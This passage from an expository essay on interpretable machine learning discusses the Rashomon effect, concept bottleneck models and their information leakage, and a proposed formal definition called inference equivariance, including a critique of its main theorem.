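Constraints would be much less attractive if they usually made predictions worse. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that they do, because the most accurate models are complex. He also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin uses this effect to argue against him, because if many models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

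Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of good models as every f for which

L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error someone will tolerate. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%.

A large set of about equally accurate models does not have to contain a simple one. The argument also has to assume that simple functions can come close to complex ones. Suppose the best model is 2x + 0.03x², where x lies between 0 and 1, and any model whose predictions stay within 0.05 of it is about as accurate. Then 2x is in the set, because it never differs from the best model by more than 0.03. If the best model zigzagged steeply, no straight line would come close enough.

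Noise makes large sets of good models more likely. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that when outcomes are partly random, a complex model tends to fit accidents in the training data and do badly on new cases. The analyst then has to move to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is nearly as good as its best member. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the last step with decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, where the share of good models fell as the class became more complex. But a class with a larger share of good models can still have a worse best model. On all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues examined, making a very simple class more complex reduced the error at first and only later stopped helping.

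Their work also suggests that a designer can run several standard algorithms as a preliminary check before the harder search for the best constrained model. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the set of good models may be large, and a search for a simple one is more likely to succeed.

A good deal of evidence shows that such searches succeed on tables of meaningful variables. When Breiman published his argument, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, replied that his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a model made of readable curves with nine alternatives. The readable model scored 0.8430, an ordinary neural network 0.8432, and a large network pretrained on tables 0.8440. The readable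 model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the pretrained network took over 19 minutes.

Some apparent losses of accuracy come from poor searches. CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, chooses one split at a time and never revises a bad one. On a standard test problem, it produced a tree with 16 endpoints that was right on 69.44% of new cases. A newer algorithm that searched for the best balance of accuracy and size found a tree with nine endpoints that was right on 73.15%. But better searches take longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

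The argument weakens when outcomes contain little noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is no randomness to make a simple model as accurate as a complex one. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. She still thinks designers can make these networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The user can see which parts it compared, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, which is less transparent than adding points.

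Rudin's claim that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate also depends on what counts as interpretable. She and her colleagues concede that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between interpretability and accuracy because he considered only linear models and trees like CART's, while she includes sums of curves. Including them is reasonable, since a sum of curves can be readable. But if the designer may loosen the constraints whenever they reduce accuracy, the claim becomes difficult to refute.

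The existence of many good models is also a problem for anyone who trains a model first and explains it later. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of them, and another training run might have produced a model that works differently. The paper proposes fixing in advance which concepts a language model's explanations can use and how to calculate each concept's contribution, so that both stay the same across training runs.

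### Who chooses the constraints

Rudin's definition requires a designer to impose constraints that help people understand the model, but it doesn't specify which constraints do. Her main reason for preferring few terms is psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. That research is about memory, so it doesn't establish that judges understand a particular rule list. In the apartment-price experiments, even a formula with two terms did not help lay people notice when the model was wrong.

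Rudin and colleagues choose constraints by building several models that satisfy the known ones, asking experts to pick between them, and using the experts' reasons to refine the definition. They compare this to choosing a measure of accuracy, which also varies with the problem. The comparison is only partly fair. Two teams that agree on a measure of accuracy can check each other's results, but experts who choose a model because they find it clear may be wrong about how well they understand it.

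Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, object that people still judge which models are inherently explainable by metrics or by "we know it when we see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim had made a similar complaint eight years earlier. Merry, Riddle and Warren propose breaking a model into parts, attaching a checkable explanation to each, and seeing whether the explanations combine to explain the whole model. By this criterion, a neural network with few connections may count as inherently explainable even when a large regression does not, despite the regression's simple form.

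Users may not want a model with few terms. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier research that found people distrust very simple accounts of complicated matters. A loan officer, for example, may prefer several small models, such as one for the length of an applicant's credit history and one for past defaults, with a final step that combines them. The combined model is larger than a single short formula, but it is organised the way the officer thinks about a loan.

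Defining interpretability by a model's form is harder for images, because a short formula explains something only if its variables already mean something to the reader, as age and blood pressure do. A classifier could add the brightness of three pixels and report a chair if the total exceeded 1.2. A reader could calculate its output without learning what the pixels had to do with chairs. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels.

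### Interpretability without domain knowledge

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate the form of a model from the meaning of its variables. In their definition, interpretability is about whether someone can understand or approximate how a model turns inputs into outputs, and is "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". They define explainability as the further ability to connect the model to what scientists already know.

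Newton's law of gravity is the main example. The force between two masses is G·m₁·m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Changing the value of G leaves the law equally interpretable, because its form stays the same. A physicist can tell from the form alone that doubling G doubles the force and that closed orbits are possible. Connecting G to the strength of gravity in the real world is part of explaining the law. Some formulas for how dark matter is distributed are interpretable but not fully explainable, because cosmologists know how each parameter changes the curve but not why it has that shape.

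Rudin's definition of interpretability takes domain knowledge into account, so a model that predicted lower insurance risk for drivers with worse records could fail it. Gambhir and colleagues would treat this conflict with insurers' knowledge as a matter of explainability. They also describe a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. This need not contradict Rudin, because a less expressive model can be just as accurate. A straight line is less expressive than a neural network but predicts just as well when the data follow a line.

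Gambhir and colleagues' definition leaves out the data and the subject matter, but it still depends partly on the user. A definition based only on a model's form would make Newton's law equally interpretable to a physicist and a child. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition makes it more interpretable to the physicist, because the physicist can predict its results more accurately. Gambhir and colleagues also allow for differences between people. They write that "the model designer or user decides what they can interpret", and warn readers not to treat their ranking of models as definitive. They also say that nobody can interpret a model they cannot access, however simple it is, which would make COMPAS interpretable to its owners but not to a defendant.

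The distinction does help describe the three-pixel classifier, which is interpretable in form but not explainable. A designer who wants a model to be both has to control what the variables mean as well as how the model combines them, for example by making a network compute its answer from concepts that people can name.

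## Concept bottleneck models: requiring decisions to pass through human concepts

A radiologist grades arthritis in a knee X-ray by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built neural networks that first predict each of these signs and then compute the grade from the predictions. The predictions are called a "bottleneck" because the X-ray can affect the grade only through them.

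The model consists of two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The encoder, g, takes an image x and produces one number for each concept. The second function, f, takes only those numbers and produces the answer, ŷ. An engineer can convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for mispredicted concepts. Only the training images need labels for the concepts and the answer, because the trained model predicts both for new images.

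Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, while f separately learns to compute the answer from the true labels. f therefore meets the encoder's mistakes only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and f then learns from its predictions, so f can adjust to the encoder's typical mistakes. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

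error in the answer + λ · error in the concepts

A large λ keeps the encoder's outputs close to the concept labels. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not correspond to the concepts.

### Accuracy on knees and birds

The researchers used 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. X-ray grades ran from 0 to 3, and the error below is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true grades.

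| Training | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and with sequential training the model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The bird encoders got about 3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9% when the researchers tried to read the attributes out of an ordinary network after training.

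Concepts also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model misidentified 48.2%. Many species have black wings, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds, which made any one background less useful for predicting that concept.

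A user can also correct the concepts by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the predicted value and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the encoder's predictions with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best because its f had learned from true labels.

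No radiologist took part, so these results show what perfect corrections would achieve. The results for birds are particularly optimistic, because the researchers had given every bird of a species the same attributes. However, in a joint model with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the X-ray error, so f was evidently using something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

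### The definition behind the design

By this design's definition, a model is interpretable if its decisions depend only on concepts the user shares. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call this property representation interpretability and distinguish it from functional interpretability, which requires f to be a function that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. The knee model had only representation interpretability, because its ten clinical concepts went into a three-layer neural network. The bird model used a single layer of weights, which is simpler, but connecting 112 attributes to 200 species still takes 22,400 weights.

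This definition is more useful to a designer than most. It specifies a layer to build and a quantity to minimise, it rules out ordinary networks, and it works for models that take pixels as input, where a limit on the number of terms does not. But Koh and colleagues built a model whose decisions depend only on numbers trained to predict the concepts, and those numbers can also carry other information.

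### How a concept score leaks information

Suppose an encoder estimates the probability that a handwritten digit is a 4, and f uses that estimate to classify the digit as odd or even. The encoder gives a 9 a score of 0.08, because a 9 looks a little like a 4, and gives a 0 a score of 0.01. Both scores correctly indicate "not a 4", but f can learn to answer "odd" whenever the score is above 0.05, and will then classify both digits correctly. This is called leakage, because the variable named "is a 4" has passed on information about the digit that its name doesn't describe. If the encoder passed on only yes or no, it would output "no" for both digits, and f could not distinguish them.

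Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran an experiment much like this. They used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on a collection of digits that contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Because half the digits were odd, f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. They had trained the model sequentially, so the encoder was not trained to help distinguish odd from even. They explain that the score for "is a 4", for example, reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and so also contains some information about where the image lies among the other images.

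Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Two signs determine the answer when they match, which happens half the time, and otherwise leave a coin flip, so accuracy from those concepts alone can't exceed 75%. Jointly trained models with a small enough λ exceeded 90%. Adding an unlabeled unit to capture the missing concept did not reliably work, and the named units still carried information about each other.

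The X-ray models leaked too. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained them with one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models, which were supposed to use only that concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Using all ten concepts reduced the error only to 0.42. Independent training gave errors close to those from the true concepts, because f had learned from concept labels that contained no extra information. Some of the joint model's advantage on birds may therefore have come from leakage.

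Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to find which pixels affected each bird attribute. The map for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and the one for leg colour missed the leg, even in the independently trained model. They acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task, but the labels give another reason to expect this result. If all birds of a species have the same attribute labels, an encoder can recognise the species from any part of the bird and infer leg colour without locating the legs.

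A person who reads a leaky model can draw false conclusions from it. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. If its score for "increased tremors" predicts the disease well, a doctor may conclude that tremors predict the disease, but the score could be predictive because of other information it contains. Corrections also become unreliable, because overwriting the score deletes that hidden information along with the mistake.

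Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a variable can carry information beyond its concept because training requires it to contain all the information about that concept, but doesn't require it to contain only that. A variable could in principle encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective. They measured how much the variables revealed about properties that were not among the concepts, beyond what the true concepts would reveal, on a scale from 0% (nothing) to 100% (everything). On a set of images of simple objects, an ordinary network scored 35.0% and a concept bottleneck model 28.1%. On birds, both scored 3.8%. The bottleneck removed little of this information in either case, although on birds there was little to remove.

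### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also give the right answers when its variables have the wrong names. In an example from the 2025 paper by Barbiero and colleagues, a model decides whether a pictured digit, 0 or 1, is even. Its concepts have the Latin names *nulla* (zero) and *unum* (one), but the variable named *unum* switches on for pictures of 0 and the one named *nulla* for pictures of 1. Every answer is still correct because f maps *unum* to even. A user who trusted the names would think the model treats 1 as even.

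This is a reasoning shortcut. Unlike leakage, it can occur even when each variable carries exactly one yes-or-no fact, so rounding the scores doesn't prevent it. Testing the final answers cannot reveal it either. An engineer could fix f in advance so that zero must lead to "even" and one to "odd", which would make the swap produce wrong answers. But if the pictures also included 2s, the model could still swap zero and two without getting any answer wrong.

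Concept bottleneck models normally have concept labels, which are the obvious way to align the model's concepts with the user's. The two may not match when labels are missing or wrong, or when a designer relies on training on the final answers alone to produce the right concepts. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the model then needs another mechanism to align them. Designers can match variables to concepts during training, or test the variables afterwards and rename them.

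### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to stop concept scores from leaking information is to round each one to yes or no before it reaches f. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with unrounded scores was highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from such concepts.

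Rounding does not make the concepts meaningful, though. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random boundaries through a set of digit images and treated the side of each boundary on which an image fell as a concept. f classified digits as odd or even with 92.4% accuracy from the scores and 78.3% from the rounded answers. Enough yes-or-no answers can describe an image fairly well, even if none of the questions means anything to a person.

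Almudévar and colleagues instead added a penalty during training. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pushes the variable towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the variable were exactly 3 for every bird with black wings, it would contain no other information about the bird. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models trained under the strictest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small everyday photographs, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

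| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Accuracy collapsed on the first two datasets because the concepts there were poor predictors of the answer, and the researchers had deliberately left out relevant properties. The original model could reach 99.9% only because it did not decide by its stated concepts alone, as its design suggested it would. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower figure should not count against the repaired model, which seems right if the aim is a model that decides by its stated concepts. A hospital would still be unable to use a model with such low accuracy. The penalty also does not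 guarantee less leakage. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by three points while removing hardly any.

Other designers accept that the concepts are incomplete and add a side channel that carries more information from the image to f. Koh and colleagues had warned that this would make correcting a concept less clean, because the side channel might also contain information about that concept. The side channel restores accuracy, but it makes it unclear how much of the decision still depends on the concepts.

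Debot and Marra measure this by running the model twice, once normally and once with the side channel held at a value that does not depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer. If the answers agree on 600 of 1,000 test images, the score is 60%. They use a standard inequality to bound the score on new images of the same kind. For this example they report a range of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%.

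They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, sometimes even when the concepts contained all the necessary information. Penalizing disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance, and the designer can choose how much accuracy to give up by changing the strength of the penalty. In one comparison on celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered a model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted the large weights in the model's final layer, many of which had belonged to unnamed side-channel variables, to concepts such as grey hair.

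The tradeoff can be much worse when f is simple. Suppose the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute this, because if either concept is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. A side channel can supply the missing combinations, such as "the first concept without the second", so that f only has to add them up. This makes the model accurate, but it moves part of the reasoning into the side channel, where nobody can read it. When Debot and Marra tested models on adding two handwritten digits, those with a linear f could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A model with rules taken from a decision tree came close to both, so the difficulty came from the choice of f.

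None of these methods shows a user what in an image makes the encoder predict grey hair. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) replaces direct concept prediction with a model that cuts an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar of a limited set of prototypes. The prototypes are image fragments taken from the training data, and each has a list of concepts that the matched part inherits. Then f computes the answer from the rounded concepts. A user can read the whole table of prototypes and concepts, and can delete a row or correct its list.

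The model was slightly less accurate than a standard concept bottleneck model, scoring 83.0% versus 84.0% on celebrity photographs and 63.4% versus 63.6% on birds. The researchers also trained it on digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels, which produced prototypes such as a picture of a 1 listed as a 5. Correcting the lists by hand raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

A table of pictures is easier to check than a layer of a neural network, but a neural network still determines which prototype an image part resembles. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more to read. For birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so the table cannot show whether the prediction of "black wings" depends on the wings.

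### What the definition left out

Read strictly, the definition "decisions depend only on concepts the user shares" forbids leakage. But a network contains only numbers, and the definition does not specify when a number counts as a concept. Koh and colleagues relied on the encoder's accuracy in predicting the concepts on held-out images, while noting that a skewed sample could make a bad encoder look good. Accuracy would miss leakage even on a perfect sample, because scores of 0.08 and 0.01 both count as correct for a digit that is not a 4.

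Almudévar and colleagues supply part of what is missing. Besides determining its concept c, each variable z should satisfy

p(z | x) = p(z | c)

which means that once someone knows whether the concept is present, the rest of the image tells them nothing more about z. This excludes leakage but not reasoning shortcuts. If every picture shows a 0 or a 1, the swapped variable *nulla* is on exactly when zero is absent. It contains all the information about zero and no other information, and its name is still wrong. A definition therefore also has to fix how the model's variables correspond to the user's words. Barbiero and colleagues require a sound translation between the two in their 2025 definition, but they acknowledge that several translations can be sound, the swapped one included, and that picking the one that matches the user's meanings takes additional information.

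A designer also needs to know what to do if the shared concepts do not determine the answer. The designer could accept lower accuracy or add a side channel with a published score. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating the gap between scores and rounded concepts as a sign that experts should look for better concepts. Koh's design left the choice to training, which encourages leakage because leakage reduces the error. The definition would also have to restrict f, since a list of ten familiar concepts is little help to a radiologist who cannot work out how the model combined them.

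Designers can build only some of these conditions into an architecture. Rounding ensures that f receives only yes or no for every possible image, and leaving out the side channel ensures that no other information reaches it. But designers can only estimate from samples whether the encoder and the user would agree about grey hair in a photograph neither has seen.

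## Inference equivariance: a formal definition proposed in 2025

Concept labels attach a user's words to a model's variables without defining what it means for the two to correspond. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero et al., August 2025) uses that correspondence to define interpretability. A model is interpretable to a user if both reach matching answers from the same input, a condition the paper calls inference equivariance.

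Their example is a function m that takes two yes-or-no features of a picture, X₁ and X₂, and outputs Y. Nobody has said what the variables mean, but a user can watch what m does with three pictures:

| Picture | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 0 in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 1 in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The user guesses that X₁ means "one", X₂ means "red" and Y means "even". The user can then get an answer for the second picture in two ways, and both give the same answer. One is to run m, which outputs 1, and translate that output as "even". The other is to translate the features first, as "not one" and "not red", work out that the digit must be a 0, and conclude that it is even without running m.

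The definition requires them to match for every input x:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here τ is the translation and h is the user's way of reasoning. On the left-hand side, the model m computes an answer and τ translates it. On the right-hand side, τ translates the input and the user reasons from there. Mathematicians draw this as a square, with m along the top, h along the bottom and τ down both sides. The square "commutes" if both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same result.

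The table has no row for a red 1, so m could output 0 for every 1, as the user expects, or only for a 1 that is not red. In the second case, m would classify a red 1 as even while the user would call it odd, so the square would hold for the first three pictures but fail for the fourth.

The equation formalizes one part of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, that users can predict a model's results correctly. It leaves out the other part, that they can do so efficiently, so it can be satisfied no matter how long each prediction takes.

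The definition also compares answers, not reasons, although Barbiero and colleagues describe it as a match between "inference mechanisms". In an appendix, they also ask that the user understand the model's parameters, so that if someone changed a weight, the user and the altered model would still agree. This condition is much stronger because it covers a whole family of models. In their 2026 paper, they conclude that being able to predict a model's output is essential "but not enough".

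### Users and degrees of agreement

The idea first appeared in February 2025 in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares it to the Turing test, which also judges a system by how it behaves with a person. Its example is Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for a thermostat with an eight-position wheel and a display that runs from 0 to 10. With the wheel at 6, the display reads 1 and he is too hot. With the wheel at 4, it reads 2 and he is comfortable. He learns to translate wheel positions into "high" and "medium" heat, and can then predict his comfort without knowing any electronics. He never needs to translate comfort back into wheel positions.

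On this view, interpretability is relative to a user. When an oil leak makes Donald's car break down, he can't work out why, but a mechanic can.

Interpretability also comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for some inputs and not others. Donald might understand positions 3 and 4 but not the rest. The degree can be measured as the share of inputs on which the routes agree, but that share depends on which inputs are counted. Almost all possible black-and-white pictures look like static, so a share taken over every picture would be a poor measure of how often a user and a model agree on handwritten digits.

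Barbiero and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanation makes the problem worse. If a simpler model stands in for the original, two squares have to commute, one between the original and the stand-in and one between the stand-in and the user. If each holds for 95% of inputs, the user and the original could disagree on as many as 10%. The warning about errors adding up is fair, but the definition mentions only the model and the user. Under it, a post-hoc explanation that let a user predict a network perfectly would make the network interpretable, whatever the explanation left out.

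### Whether any function is interpretable

Barbiero and colleagues say that in principle any function is interpretable, because "we 'only' need" a translation and a user that make the square commute. Both are easy to find, since one can leave the inputs and outputs untranslated and choose a user who performs the same calculation as the network, so that h = m.

The translation can also make the routes agree by itself. Suppose it turns each picture directly into the model's answer, and the user repeats that answer. The routes agree on every picture, but the user, who hears "even" and replies "even", understands nothing about the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses the same difficulty in philosophy under the name "triviality", and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted mapping can match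 any model to any algorithm.

Barbiero and colleagues reply that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function, which is true, but the equation doesn't include ease of understanding. The definition excludes no functions until someone specifies the user and the allowed translations, but then it can exclude many. For example, if the user knows that 1 is odd, and X₁ has to mean "one" and Y "even", then the function that calls a red 1 even is not fully interpretable to that user.

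### The number of checks

Comparing a user and a model on every possible input takes 2^D checks if there are D yes-or-no features, so the ten-by-ten picture needs 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues write, and repeat in 2026, that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is about 10^80 atoms, which is larger by a factor of about 10^50. A 17-by-17 picture would need more checks than that. The mistake does not affect their argument, since nobody can make 10^30 comparisons.

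The proposed remedy is to compress the input X into a few variables C that keep whatever matters for the output Y. Mutual information measures how much they keep. I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If half the pictures show a 0 and half show a 1, finding out whether the digit is even takes one bit of information. The variable "one" supplies that bit, while colour supplies none of it if 0s and 1s are equally likely to be red.

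If there are D features and K variables in C, the compression is "lossless" when

K ≪ D and I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

The word is slightly generous, given the approximate equality. A further condition, conditional interpretability, is that once C is known no remaining feature Xⱼ adds any information about Y:

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

This test would be too weak by itself because it takes the features one at a time. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two random pixels is black. Neither pixel alone reveals anything about Y, but together they determine it. C could omit both pixels and still pass the test, but it would fail the first condition because it would contain less information about Y than the picture does.

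If both conditions hold, the model splits into an encoder from X to C and a predictor from C to Y, as a concept bottleneck model does. All pictures with the same values in C share a row of the table, so the user can compare answers once for each combination of values instead of once for each picture. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations.

Barbiero and colleagues justify the compression with the manifold hypothesis, a common assumption that realistic inputs vary in far fewer ways than their raw features would allow. Photographs of faces, for example, differ in ways such as pose and lighting, while most arrangements of pixels are not faces. The hypothesis makes it plausible that a small C exists, but its variables may not mean anything to a person, as with the list [−2.2, 1.3, 0.1], which represents one compressed picture in the paper.

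### Translations that preserve concepts

To give the variables meaning, Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of words together with the set of objects they describe. They adapt this from Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics. In slightly simplified form, their example has five objects:

| Object | Red | One | Zero | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
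| A 0 in another colour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A red 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A 1 in another colour | no | yes | no | no |
| A red object that is neither digit | yes | no | no | no |

The word "red" describes three objects, and "red" is the only word true of all three. Searching from the word to its objects and back therefore returns only "red", so the word and its three objects are closed and form a concept. The word "zero" describes two objects, but both are also even, so the same search returns "zero" and "even". In this collection, the two words belong to a single concept.

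A translation is sound if it preserves concepts, which means that an object described by a word is also described by the word's translation. For example, "red" can be soundly translated as the Latin *rubrum* but not as *unum* (one), because a red 0 is not a one. This requirement rules out translating a picture directly into the model's answer, since a sound translation goes word by word and cannot do calculations along the way.

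However, soundness depends on the collection of objects. With these five, one could translate "even" as *nulla* (zero) and no object would contradict it, but the translation would fail if the collection also included a picture of a 2. A designer who checks soundness on the training pictures therefore can't be sure that it will hold for the next picture, just as one who checks answers on them can't be sure that the next answer will be correct.

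### Theorem 1

The paper's only theorem combines compression and translation. For a model with D input features, it states that one can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if

- the output is conditionally interpretable given a lossless set of K concepts, with K < D, and
- the translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

The proof that these conditions are sufficient is short. Given the concepts, the output doesn't depend on anything else in the input. Because the translation is sound, the user can read each concept separately. In the worst case the user has to go through all 2^K combinations of concepts, and 2^K is less than exp(D) whenever K is less than D. To prove that the conditions are necessary, Barbiero and colleagues drop them one at a time. With K at least as large as D, they say, verification would take exp(K) steps, which is too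 many. Without conditional interpretability it would take even more, and with an unsound translation the user could not read the variables at all. (The appendix has the labels "necessity" and "sufficiency" the wrong way round.)

Some of the problems are minor errors in counting and notation. The theorem allows a concept to take any whole-number value, but the proof covers only yes-or-no concepts. Ten concepts with ten values each have 10 billion combinations, while ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024. Also, if exp(D) means e^D, brute force already meets the target on yes-or-no inputs, because 2^D is less than e^D. The intended claim is presumably "fewer steps than brute force".

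Even then, K < D doesn't guarantee a large reduction in the number of checks. Compressing 100 pixels to 99 yes-or-no concepts would only halve it, from 1.3 × 10^30 to 6.3 × 10^29. The bird model described earlier had 112 attributes, which allow about 5 × 10^33 combinations, more than the number of possible ten-by-ten pictures. The method is practical only if K is small or the predictor has a structure that reduces the work further.

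The more serious problem is that going through the 2^K combinations doesn't test the encoder. It checks only the step from concepts to output, but the definition covers the whole route from picture to output. Suppose the predictor outputs "even" whenever the concept "one" is off, and the user agrees for every combination of concepts. If the encoder mistakes a slanted 1 for a 0, the model will output "even" for a picture the user calls "odd", so the square fails even though every row of the table passed.

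The proof avoids this by assuming that the translation is sound for every concept, which amounts to assuming that the encoder and the user apply the words to the same pictures. Nobody knows how to check this assumption exhaustively. Koh's bird encoders got about 3% of attributes wrong. If ten concepts each had a 3% error rate and the errors were independent, about 26% of pictures would have at least one wrong concept.

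In an extreme case, the assumption hides all of a model's reasoning in the encoder, where the user can't follow it. Any network that answers yes or no can serve as the encoder, with its answer as the only concept and a predictor that passes the concept on unchanged. The compression is lossless because the concept contains all the information in the picture about the answer. K is 1, and two checks verify the predictor. If the network happens to classify pictures as a person would, the translation is also sound.

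Barbiero and colleagues had offered the partial defence in February that a user can understand one step of a process without understanding the steps before it. A doctor can reason from a blood test without knowing the chemistry behind it, but only because someone else has established that the test is accurate. An encoder needs similar evidence, normally from a sample. If a user and an encoder agreed on all the concepts in 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, one could be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 0.1% of pictures from the same source. But comparing the model's final answers with the user's on 3,000 pictures would give the same assurance about the answers, without any concepts. The concepts add an exact check of the second step and a way to find which step went wrong.

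The claim that compression is necessary is mistaken for a different reason. It assumes that the only way to verify agreement is to go through a table. Suppose the model and the user are both known to calculate a score of the form

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

Comparing their scores when every feature is 0 shows whether they use the same b. Comparing the scores again with one feature at a time set to 1 shows whether they use the same weights. If the scores agree on these D + 1 inputs, they agree on all inputs. For the ten-by-ten picture, this takes 101 comparisons instead of 1.3 × 10^30 and keeps every pixel.

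This shortcut works only if the user reports a score, because a yes or no would not reveal the weights, and if someone knows in advance that the user reasons by adding things up. The 2026 definition makes that kind of knowledge about the user a requirement. Still, the example shows that a known structure can replace compression. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* had nearly made this point already, using a hypothetical thermostat with 100 knobs. If the knobs act independently, the number of interactions needed to understand the thermostat grows only in proportion to the number of knobs.

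A narrower version of the theorem is still useful. If a small number K of yes-or-no concepts is sufficient for the output, and the user and the encoder apply them identically, then 2^K comparisons are enough to establish whether the user can predict the model. This is a good reason to prefer a few well-tested concepts, but it doesn't prove that interpretable models must have them.

### The blueprint

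From the definition and its remedies, Barbiero and colleagues derive a general plan for an interpretable model with three parts.

The first is an encoder that compresses the input into concepts. Its output should change when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters. Rotating a picture of a red digit should not affect the concept "red", while repainting a red background blue should switch "red" off and "blue" on. A designer can build this behaviour into the architecture or encourage it by training on altered pictures.

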